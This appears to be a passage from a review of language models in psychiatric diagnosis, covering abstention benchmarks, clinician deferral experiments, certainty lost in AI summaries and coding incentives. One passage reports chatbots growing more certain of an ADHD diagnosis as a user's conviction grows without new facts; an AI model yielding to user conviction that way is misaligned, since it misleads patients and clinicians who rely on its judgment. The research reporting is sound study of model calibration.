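In one version of the test, nine models received each note in full, with permission to abstain. Most still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient for one. The table shows the four models that the researchers ran five times each. Its last three columns count only cases in which both the model and the psychiatrists gave a diagnosis.

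| Model | Under-abstention | Over-abstention | Correct full code | Correct category | Correct group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-8B | 91.6% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 40.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% | 40.5% | 60.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 47.7% | 79.4% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24.0% | 58.3% | 37.5% | 53.9% | 88.2% |

Mistral was much more cautious than the others, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the notes that did support a diagnosis. Med42, a model trained for medicine, had the highest under-abstention and the lowest accuracy of the four.

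Whether Mistral's more frequent abstention is worthwhile depends on how many notes are insufficient for a diagnosis. In Safe-Psych, both psychiatrists judged 81% of the notes sufficient and 9% insufficient, and they disagreed about the remaining 10%. If 9% of 1,000 notes were insufficient, using Mistral instead of GPT-5.4 would avoid about 41 unsupported diagnoses but add about 399 needless abstentions. If half were insufficient, it would avoid about 231 and add about 219.

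Many hospitals probably have a larger share of insufficient notes than Safe-Psych. Presacan and colleagues kept only notes that mentioned both a psychiatric and a psychological examination, sorted them by length and took the first 1,100, presumably the longest. The 9% of notes that are insufficient amount to only about 94, so a single note changes a model's under-abstention rate by about 1 percentage point. When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its under-abstention rate fell from 24.2% to 18.9% and then rose to 23.2%, a change of about five notes each way.

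In another version, the models received one section at a time with a prompt that asked for a diagnosis and mentioned that more information might follow. After the first section, the right action was usually to ask for more information. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 less than 10% of the time. The models made most of their diagnoses before the psychiatrists thought the note supported one. These premature diagnoses were less accurate than on-time ones at every level, from the full code to the broad group.

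When prompted to ask when unsure and abstain if necessary, the models made far fewer premature diagnoses but missed more diagnoses.

The psychiatrists read the whole note before choosing the first section that gave enough information for a diagnosis. This may have made the early sections seem clearer than they would to a doctor meeting the patient. The researchers therefore consider the test lenient, meaning that a diagnosis that counts as premature on this test would probably also be premature by a stricter standard.

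Every tested model read English notes that a language model had translated from Romanian. The researchers had the notes translated back and found the meaning well preserved, but they warn that the translation may have changed expressions of doubt. This matters because the test measures whether a model notices doubt. All the notes came from one hospital, and about 77% of the patients were women.

Safe-Psych also has no separate category for a fallback answer. GPT-5.4, itself one of the tested models, sorted every answer by whether it named a diagnosis and whether it asked for specific information. Its instructions' example of a committed diagnosis was "Unspecified depressive disorder (F32.9)", with an explanation that the severity, recurrence and possible bipolar disorder were unknown. A provisional diagnosis also counted as committed.

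If a note established depression but not its type, the test's rules would have classed a diagnosis of unspecified depression as under-abstention, although it might have been the best answer available. Some of the under-abstention in the table may therefore consist of reasonable fallback answers, but Presacan and colleagues did not count them.

### Where the psychiatrists disagreed

Both psychiatrists judged about 849 of the notes sufficient. Based on the agreement rates given earlier (79.9% for the full code, 81.0% for the category and 89.5% for the group), about 170 of these notes have different codes. Those 170 notes divide as follows.

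| What differed | Notes | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the detail within a category, such as severity | About 9 | 5% |
| The category, within the same group | About 72 | 42% |
| The group itself | About 89 | 52% |

Leaving out the severity would therefore have resolved very few of these disagreements. More than half were about which group of disorders the patient's diagnosis belonged to, such as mood or psychotic disorders, so even the broadest fallback code within a group would not have resolved them.

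The psychiatrists usually agreed about severity. Among notes to which at least one psychiatrist gave the code for a moderate depressive episode, both gave it in 91.4%, and for a severe episode without psychotic symptoms, both gave it in 100%. They may have agreed because the psychologist's section of the notes typically includes scores from standard tests, which the researchers had grouped into ranges from mild to severe. A psychiatrist could largely read the severity from the score. In a clinic that doesn't use such tests, psychiatrists could easily disagree more about severity.

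The psychiatrists agreed much less on some of the unspecified codes. The same measure was 62.8% for unspecified dementia, 39.1% for unspecified organic personality disorder (a change of personality caused by a brain condition) and 36.7% for acute psychosis of unspecified type. These conditions may be harder to diagnose, or psychiatrists may differ about when to leave the type open. In either case, "unspecified" is likely to be a less reliable reference answer than "moderate".

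Models gain more than psychiatrists do from giving a less specific answer. About a third of GPT-5.4's wrong codes were in the right category, compared with about 5% of the psychiatrists' disagreements. In *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), which tested 18 models on psychiatric diagnosis, Qwen3-Max also chose the right broad category more often (83.15% of cases) than the exact disorder (52.67%).

Not all of GPT-5.4's improvement comes from severity, because the last digit of an ICD-10 code can also give a type, such as paranoid schizophrenia. The 85.8% at the group level is less useful than it looks, because "mood disorder" covers both depression and bipolar disorder, which need different treatment.

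### One diagnosis or two

Sometimes a record only narrows the diagnosis to two disorders. Safe-Psych counts an answer that leaves two diagnoses open as an abstention, unless the model also asks for specific information. *MentalBench* instead tests whether a model can recognize when two diagnoses should stay open.

The test has 24,750 synthetic cases covering 23 disorders. Its creators worked with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist to turn the criteria in DSM-5 (the edition before DSM-5-TR) into a network of rules, which three language models used to write the cases. Each case comes with four disorders as possible answers, and the model must choose every correct answer and no others. In 13,050 cases, the text includes the fact that decides between two similar disorders, so only one answer is correct. For depression and bipolar disorder, that fact is whether the patient has a history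 of mania or hypomania. In another 6,525 cases, the deciding fact is missing and both disorders are correct.

| Model | Correct when one diagnosis is right | Correct when two should stay open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.5% | 55.4% |

Models that did well on cases with one disorder tended to do badly on cases with two, and vice versa. The commercial models usually diagnosed only one disorder even when the evidence fitted two. The open models often overdiagnosed, keeping a second disorder that the evidence had ruled out.

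Exact scoring makes part of this trade-off automatic. A model that always names one disorder must score 0% in the last column, and a model that always names two must score 0% in the other, so in either case the two percentages can add up to at most 100. None of the 22 models reached that total, so none did better than a model could by always naming the same number of disorders. The highest total was 95.0, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A total below 100 does not prove that the models ignored the missing fact, because they also made mistakes about which disorders were plausible.

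The models' knowledge of the criteria was mostly sound. When the prompt stated that only one answer was right, all of them did well on the cases with a single diagnosis. They had difficulty determining how many diagnoses the evidence supported, which a clinician using the system can't specify in advance.

*MentalBench* has no option for an unspecified diagnosis either. For a patient who may have depression or bipolar disorder, DSM-5-TR's "unspecified mood disorder" would cover both, but a model could only select the two disorders by name. The test may even reward unsupported diagnoses. Another 3,450 cases are informal accounts by patients, which *MentalBench* describes both as below the diagnostic thresholds and as containing the minimum evidence for a diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the expected disorder in 91.2% of them. A model that declined to answer would have been marked wrong every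 time, even if a psychiatrist would have wanted to ask more questions.

The two experts also rated how well 220 of the cases matched the diagnostic criteria. The average ratings were above 4 out of 5, but the experts gave the same rating only 55.5% of the time.

### What each improvement cost

The four tests use different cases and scores, so their percentages can't be compared directly. It is more useful to compare how many overdiagnoses each change removed with how many missed diagnoses it added.

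| Change | Overdiagnoses removed | Missed diagnoses added | Removed for each one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 3 | 18 |
| Decision trees, GPT-4o (per 100 conditions) | 75 | 6 | 13 |
| Second check, GPT-4.1 | 36 | 5 | 7 |
| Second check, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Second check, o3-pro | 8 | 9 | 0.9 |
| o3-pro instead of GPT-4.1, no check | 60 | 10 fewer | No cost |

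The last column shows when a change is worthwhile. The second check improves GPT-4.1 unless a missed diagnosis is more than about seven times as bad as an overdiagnosis. It improves o3-pro only if an overdiagnosis is worse than a missed diagnosis.

The decision trees and the second check on the two ordinary models removed many overdiagnoses while adding few missed diagnoses. The gains were largest where the model had first listed far too many diagnoses, so a current model that already gives short lists would probably gain less. None of these studies tested the trees on incomplete hospital notes, where they might help more because they make the model look for each fact separately.

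The other changes mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. In Safe-Psych, models were allowed to abstain but learned nothing new about the patient, and those that made fewer diagnoses from insufficient notes generally abstained more often when the notes were sufficient. In MentalBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 72 percentage points higher than Qwen 3 8B when one diagnosis is right, but 40 points lower when two should stay open. The test has twice as many cases of the first kind, which favours Claude's overall score, but a clinic may see a different mix.

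A needless abstention can also do less harm than the missed diagnoses in the table, since a clinician can still diagnose a deferred patient.

### Tests of newer models

The models in the two vignette studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced most of those in the other two tests too. In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in July and August 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese model Doubao Seed2.1. They wrote 24 scenarios in which an adult wonders whether they have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In eight of these, the evidence never becomes sufficient for a diagnosis.

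Each scenario had two versions, both five messages long. In one, the user added clinical facts, such as whether the difficulties went back to childhood. In the other, the user only became more convinced of the diagnosis, first by an online screening test and then by posts about ADHD, and finally asked the model to confirm it. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it was more certain than the information allowed.

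In the eight insufficient scenarios, the models failed in 8.3% of answers when the user added facts and in 23.3% when only the user's conviction grew. Across all 24 scenarios, the failure rate when only conviction grew rose from 9.7% after the first message to 29.2% before the user asked for confirmation, and to 38.2% after the last message.

| Model | Failures when facts were added | Failures when only conviction grew |
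|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| Doubao Seed2.1 | 12.9% | 30.8% |

These rates look much better than those in Safe-Psych, but the tasks differ. Safe-Psych required a diagnosis and a code, while a chatbot answering a worried user can recommend an assessment without naming a diagnosis. Qin and colleagues scored such intermediate answers separately, on a five-point scale that includes "insufficient evidence" and "possible, and worth assessing". This makes their study closer to a test of fallback answers than any of the four main studies.

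Some of the effect may come from the wording. By the last message, the prompts in which conviction grew were longer and mentioned ADHD about six times, compared with once in the other version. The raters could also see which version they were scoring. Even so, the result supports the earlier advice to store a person's opinion about the diagnosis separately from the findings.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews. The models read transcripts, while the clinicians watched the full recordings. Both groups rated 100 possible symptoms and signs and could answer "not assessable" for any of them. Even for items that a transcript can reveal, the models chose "not assessable" 19.4% of the time and the clinicians 11.4%. The clinicians inferred symptoms that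 an expert panel did not find more often than the models did.

This is the opposite of Safe-Psych, in which most models diagnosed too readily. One possible reason is that the models in this study judged one symptom at a time, which makes missing information easier to notice than when they are asked for a whole diagnosis. The study had only three interviews, so it only weakly supports this explanation. But a developer could try the same approach by having the model mark each criterion as present, absent or not assessable, then using ordinary software to find the most specific diagnosis that the marks support.

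## How clinicians respond when the model abstains

The harm an abstention does depends on what the clinician does next. Most studies of deferral don't observe this step. They combine a model's answers with decisions clinicians made on the same cases without the model, and calculate how accurate the two would have been together. This assumes that clinicians who learn the model has abstained decide exactly as they would have without it.

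Hiding doubtful answers is reasonable because wrong suggestions mislead people. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Some doctors would also welcome a model that abstains. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

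### Simulated deferral

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use a diagnostic model's answer or send the image to a clinician. It needs only the model's confidence score. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers to a clinician at the scores where clinicians did better.

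The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. In a simulation where CoDoC deferred to that process, screening found as many cancers, recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and needed 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models. Even a confidence-based rule tuned on the test cases would have barely improved the other two.

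The radiologists had read these mammograms in ordinary screening, so nobody had told them that a model had abstained on a scan. They had also seen the full mix of scans, but a radiologist working with CoDoC would see mostly the hard ones. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed independent readings and call for studies that observe clinicians using the system. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, also describes the settings as "hypothetical".

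*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without a model's suggestions, but never with a deferral message. A system that chose between the model and an unaided radiologist was 92.0% accurate, no better than the model alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the model's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%. The system did equally well when given only the condition in question and no information about the individual X-ray, so it had probably learned which option was best for each condition.

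### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and wrote 45 case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs fail to supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians had to make three separate decisions per patient.

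Each clinician worked through nine cases:

1. The first three cases came without AI.
2. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them.
3. Both groups judged six more cases. In three of these, the model was wrong about at least one condition.

Each prediction was a score from 0 ("unlikely") to 100 ("likely"). The second group saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had chosen to withhold. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that the model's prediction could be positive or negative when it deferred, and that they should judge for themselves.

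The table covers only the decisions affected by withholding. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working alone.

| | Alone | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
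| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Overdiagnoses | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Nearly all the withheld scores were wrong, so when a patient had the condition, the withheld score almost always indicated that it was unlikely. Clinicians who saw this misleading score left 41% of such conditions untreated, and those who instead saw the message "the model defers to you" left 42% untreated.

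The results for diagnosis are less alarming. Diagnostic accuracy, the main preregistered outcome, returned almost to its starting level. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev (2026)*, a paper on model confidence, cites the experiment as showing that clinicians told of an abstention "miss more diagnoses and treatments" than with no model. The experiment provides good evidence for the claim about treatments, but its evidence on diagnoses is only suggestive.

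*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar gap between diagnosis and treatment among residents reading breast scans. Residents who had classified a scan correctly still changed their management plan to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. A builder who tests only whether clinicians name the right condition could miss this kind of harm.

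Withholding the doubtful predictions still gave the best accuracy overall. On the other 107 of the 135 predictions, where the model was mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group that had the doubtful ones withheld. Weighted by the number of predictions in each set, overall accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the doubtful ones withheld.

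### Who omitted more, and why

Deferrals increased omitted treatments more among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice. Their omission rate rose from 30% when they worked alone to 43% when the model deferred, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among clinicians with earlier experience. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test it for significance. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, so experience with AI may not be the cause. Length of medical training made little difference to the increase in omissions, which was 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

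The researchers propose two explanations. Clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the condition is absent, even though they had confirmed that it doesn't mean this. Alternatively, the conditions that still have a score may come to mind more easily and seem more likely. Someone who sees "heart failure: 85" beside "pneumonia: the model defers to you" may treat the heart failure and forget to prescribe antibiotics. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

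Both resemble what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error, in which a professional fails to act because the software did not prompt them to. The clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked alone (1.17). They seem to have noticed the difficulty without becoming more willing to treat.

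The experiment has several limits:

- **Written cases.** The clinicians completed an online survey and treated nobody. They might be more careful, or more hurried, on a ward.
- **Little training.** They saw one example and answered one question about deferral. More practice might reduce the omissions.
- **Withholding based on known answers.** The researchers chose which scores to hide by checking them against the true diagnoses, so about 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A real model can only hide the scores it is unsure of, and many of those would be right.
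- **Fixed order.** The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any change from that baseline.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for omitted treatments runs from 22% to 42% for clinicians alone and from 31% to 53% with deferrals.

### Experiments outside medicine

An earlier experiment found that a deferral notice helped. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers did not tell participants that it had deferred on every one. Each photograph came with no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

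Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral notice alone. The researchers suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction as well removed most of the gain, and the published averages imply an accuracy of about 59% with both messages. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction scored 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

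This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that radiologists sometimes did better with a suggestion. But their system showed a suggestion only where past readings indicated that it would help, while the wildlife model was designed to be wrong on half of the photographs.

The wildlife task was also much simpler than the hospital one. Each photograph needed a single yes or no, so when the model deferred without a prediction, participants had no other model output to consider. In Jabbour and colleagues' cases, the model deferred on some conditions but still gave scores for others, which could draw attention away from the withheld ones. The studies also differed in their participants and in the consequences of a mistake. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

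Abstaining can also change how people treat the model's later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. One group always received advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who had seen the model abstain accepted its later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who always got advice. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% after abstentions and 73.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

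The confident participants also found the task less tiring when the model sometimes abstained. If clinicians resemble these participants, occasional abstentions could keep them attentive to the advice the model does give. But because all the advice in this experiment was good and the researchers withheld it at random, the results are weak evidence of how well clinicians would handle the cases on which a diagnostic model abstains.

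### Where simulation and experiment disagree

If the usual assumption were right, people who received a deferral notice would perform as they did without a model. The table compares that prediction with the results.

| Measure | Predicted by the assumption | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions, Jabbour and colleagues | 62% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given, Jabbour and colleagues | 31% | 42% |
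| Unneeded treatments given, Jabbour and colleagues | 40% | 41% |
| Correctly judged photographs, Bondi and colleagues | 58.4% | 61.9% |

The assumption was therefore too optimistic about the clinicians' omissions and too pessimistic about the photographs. CoDoC's simulated results could also be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and no fixed correction would make them accurate.

An error of this size can reverse a conclusion. In the 1,000-patient example used for scoring, the clinician had to find at least 40 of the 60 affected patients the model deferred. A clinician who missed 31% of them would find about 41, and one who missed 42% would find about 35. In a simulation, the abstaining model would look slightly better than the one that always answers, but it would do worse in use.

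Results from real screening are more encouraging. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The AI marked scans it rated normal or suspicious with high confidence and gave no prediction for the rest. According to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than screening without it, and recalled fewer women.

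A system that abstains can therefore be part of a screening programme that finds more disease. But PRAIM's totals combine the effects of the AI's predictions and its abstentions, so they don't show whether radiologists were less careful with the unmarked scans. The radiologists had also learned how to interpret the AI's output before the system went live.

Other recent work with clinicians doesn't settle the question. In *DoC (2026)*, a single emergency clinician diagnosed 60 test conversations and then rated the decisions of a model that could defer. The ratings show one person's opinion of the model's timing, but not how clinicians act when a model defers during their own work.

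### Wording the message

A builder has to choose what appears on the clinician's screen, which can differ from the instructions in the model's prompt. The table compares four messages the clinician could see about a patient with depressive symptoms.

| Message to the clinician | How a clinician might read it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "No diagnosis" | The patient is well, or the model has no answer | Not tested in these experiments; "No advice available" is similar, but the test concerned later financial advice |
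| "The model defers to you" | The model has no opinion, or it found nothing | Tested with clinicians, who omitted more treatments; a similar notice helped with wildlife photographs |
| "Depressive disorder, severity not recorded" | The disorder is established, and somebody still has to assess its severity | Reasoned proposal |
| "Cannot exclude bipolar disorder; ask about past mania" | Bipolar disorder is still possible, and a question could help settle it | Reasoned proposal |

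"No diagnosis" is a poor way to report an abstention because it can also mean "no disorder". If clinicians already tend to read a deferral as a negative finding, this wording makes that mistake more likely. "The model defers to you" is clearer about who must decide, but it doesn't give the reason or the next step.

The message "Depressive disorder, severity not recorded" shows the clinician which part of the diagnosis is missing, which should make a false rating of "mild" less likely. But the clinician may accept the named disorder without checking it, as participants did with the wildlife model's wrong predictions. The software should therefore show this message only when the record supports a depressive disorder and rules out past mania.

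If nobody has asked about mania, the bipolar message fits better. It names the condition a clinician might otherwise forget, which should counter both causes that Jabbour and colleagues propose. A more assertive style may also help. *SimClinician (2025)*, a simulated testbed for psychologists working with diagnostic AI, cites evidence that assertive recommendations outperform cautious ones in medical tasks where missing a case matters most.

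Naming bipolar disorder in the message could make it seem more likely than it is and lead to overdiagnosis. "Past mania not recorded; ask before choosing between depression and bipolar disorder" gives the same instruction but pushes clinicians less towards either diagnosis. The software should drop the message once someone has recorded a clear answer. If it appeared for every patient with low mood, clinicians would soon learn to ignore it.

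When the model defers on one condition and gives answers for others, the display should show that condition as prominently as the rest. For the patients with respiratory failure, "Pneumonia: not assessed by the model; decide separately" could appear in the same list and type size as the scores. The software could also require an entry for each condition before the clinician closes the case, and accept "still uncertain" as an entry. These are proposals too, and an extra required entry takes time.

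A trial could compare the four messages by randomly assigning each clinician to one of them or to no model, and showing all clinicians the same records in random order. The records should include patients with and without past mania, and the abstentions should be based on a real model's confidence rather than on known answers. Counting missed and unwarranted diagnoses of bipolar disorder, and recording the treatment each clinician chose, would show whether a message that prevents missed diagnoses also causes unnecessary ones.

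## Recording, reviewing and monitoring unspecified diagnoses

Once a clinician accepts a fallback answer, it goes into the patient's record. Other clinicians, coders and models will read it, mostly without the message that first came with it, so the doubt can be lost. A label meant for a few weeks can also stay for years because nobody is responsible for replacing it.

### From "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia"

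Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarize notes. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether such summaries keep the original degree of doubt. They took 1,200 documents from hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used rule-based software to mark 9,184 statements in them as one of five types:

- certainly absent ("no evidence of pneumonia")
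- probable
- possible
- indeterminate
- something to check ("rule out pneumonia")

GPT-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote each document as a handover summary for a clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. A second prompt also told them to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table gives the range across the three models. The last two columns count only conditions that the new text still mentioned.

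| Task and prompt | Condition still mentioned | Same degree of certainty | Stated as plain fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, plain prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, told to keep doubt | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, plain prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to keep doubt | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the plain prompt, Gemini's summaries mentioned the conditions from 50 of every 100 statements in the source, 23 with the right degree of certainty and 19 as fact. With the added instruction, they mentioned 62, 39 with the right degree of certainty and 15 as fact.

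These rates don't show exactly how often "possible" became definite, because more than a third of the statements were negatives such as "no pneumonia". The software also made mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 891 of its annotations and found 82% correct. Still, the models clearly tended to remove doubt rather than add it, since they added it to only about 1% to 2% of the conditions they kept.

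When summarizing, the models seem to lose expressions of uncertainty that they can recognize. When Du and colleagues had Gemini classify single statements by how certain they were, it was right 78.4% of the time. A second model call that compares the summary with the source might therefore catch many of the changes in certainty.

HCC Buddy's *AI summaries often drop a note's diagnostic hedges* (2026), an article for medical coders, describes how this error leads to wrong codes. Under the outpatient rule, a coder who reads "possible pneumonia" in an office note codes only the cough or the abnormal X-ray. If a summary has shortened the phrase to "pneumonia", the coder records a disease that no doctor diagnosed. Dropping "possible" doesn't affect the coding of a hospital's discharge diagnosis, but it does affect coding from earlier hospital notes, which the inpatient rule doesn't cover. If a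 model drafts the discharge summary and the doctor signs it unread, the coder can't tell from the chart that anything has changed.

HCC Buddy suggests sampling AI-written notes and comparing the certainty of each diagnosis with the signed source. The benchmark contained no office notes, so a clinic needs such a sample to know its own error rate. A builder can also prevent some of these errors by having ordinary software copy the certainty field from the sample output format into every summary, so no model rewrites it.

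### The history of "not otherwise specified"

Psychiatry has long used unspecified diagnoses. DSM-IV, the manual that DSM-5 replaced in 2013, had a "not otherwise specified" (NOS) diagnosis for disorders that were serious enough to treat but fitted no specific entry. In *Diagnostic Stability of ICD/DSM First Episode Psychosis Diagnoses*, Fusar-Poli, Cappucciati and colleagues (2016) combined 42 studies in which people were diagnosed at their first psychotic episode and again an average of 4.5 years later.

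| First diagnosis | Same diagnosis later | Changed to schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 90% | |
| Depression or bipolar disorder with psychosis | 84% | 5% |
| Psychosis NOS | 36% | 31% |
| Schizophreniform disorder | 29% | 57% |

Another 10% of the patients with psychosis NOS later had schizoaffective disorder, 7% had a mood disorder with psychosis, and 6% had a disorder other than psychosis. The 36% may include people who recovered, because the researchers counted their diagnoses as unchanged.

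A label that changes this often can still be reasonable. Psychosis NOS was a placeholder until the illness became clearer, and schizophreniform disorder is temporary by definition. The harm comes when nobody reassesses the patient. Patients in these studies had a second assessment, which an ordinary clinic may never arrange.

For *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS*, Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues (2007) interviewed 170 patients at two English clinics. They found that 60% had eating disorder NOS (not otherwise specified), 35% had bulimia and 5% had anorexia. The NOS patients had been ill for eight years on average, and their symptoms were about as severe as those of the patients with bulimia. No matter how the researchers loosened the criteria for anorexia and bulimia, more than a third of the sample still had the NOS label.

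The rate was high because the classification had no entry for these patients' conditions. Missing information was not the cause, since all of them had been given a full interview. In a diagnostic model, a high fallback rate may likewise mean that the list of permitted answers is too short, in which case asking more questions will not help.

DSM-5 divided "not otherwise specified" (NOS) into "other specified" and "unspecified". It also loosened the criteria for anorexia and, as *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era* describes, made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis, partly to shrink the leftover group of patients whose eating disorder fit no specific diagnosis. Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5*, applied the old and new criteria to the files of 285 patients at a clinic in Melbourne. The leftover group fell from 99 patients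 (34.7%) to 32 (11.2%). Of the 67 who left it, 65 met the new criteria for anorexia, and 49 of those had not met the old requirement that their periods had stopped. One researcher reclassified all the patients from old notes, so the numbers may be slightly off.

The Melbourne patients had not changed. Anyone who tracks a model's fallback rate should therefore mark the date of each change to the classification, such as the introduction of F32.A in October 2021. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of a new classification for a change in the model or the patients.

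### A review date and a named missing fact

Like a provisional diagnosis, any fallback answer pending further information should include what is missing, who will get it, and a review date. The dates below are suggestions.

| Recorded answer | Missing fact | Who gets it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A70.5, single episode, severity unspecified | Severity | The treating clinician | At the next visit, or before any change of treatment |
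| 6A7Z, depressive disorder, unspecified | Earlier episodes | Staff who request the old records | When the records arrive, or after four weeks |
| Schizophreniform disorder, provisional | Whether the symptoms last | The psychiatrist | Six months after they began |
| Low mood and poor sleep | Other symptoms, daily functioning, past mania | The clinician who takes over the case | Within days |
| Other specified eating disorder | None | The treating clinician | At routine visits |

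The diagnosis in the last row needs a review even though no fact is missing, because the illness can change. *Eating disorder outcomes* cites a study of 9,031 American girls and young women in which 20% to 40% of those whose eating disorder fell just short of the full criteria later met the full criteria.

At the review, the clinician marks the answer as confirmed, changed, dropped or still open. An answer that is still open needs a new review date. If nobody can ever supply the missing fact, the clinician should record that and the reminders should stop. The software should not replace an unspecified code with a specific one unless somebody has entered a new finding. Otherwise, a model that rereads the same chart every month may eventually guess a severity.

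### Payment for specific codes

A new finding is a good reason to make a code more specific, but American payment rules add a financial one. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes two payment systems. Under fee-for-service, insurers pay for each visit or hospital stay, and pay more if the notes show a more complex case. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private health plans a sum per member that rises with the member's recorded illnesses.

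Suppose such a plan gets an extra $1,500 a year for a member with moderate major depression and nothing extra if the severity is unspecified. If coders change 300 unspecified codes to "moderate", the plan gains $450,000 a year, whether or not anybody assessed those 300 people. The clinic gains only if its contract entitles it to a share of the money. Clinics may also worry that an insurer will refuse a claim with a vague diagnosis.

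Recent evidence on AI and billing mostly concerns "scribes", which listen to a visit and draft the note. Dai and colleagues cite a report from the vendor Abridge that a Virginia health system recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise risk-adjusted payments. They also cite a study in which the number of diagnoses cancer doctors documented per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

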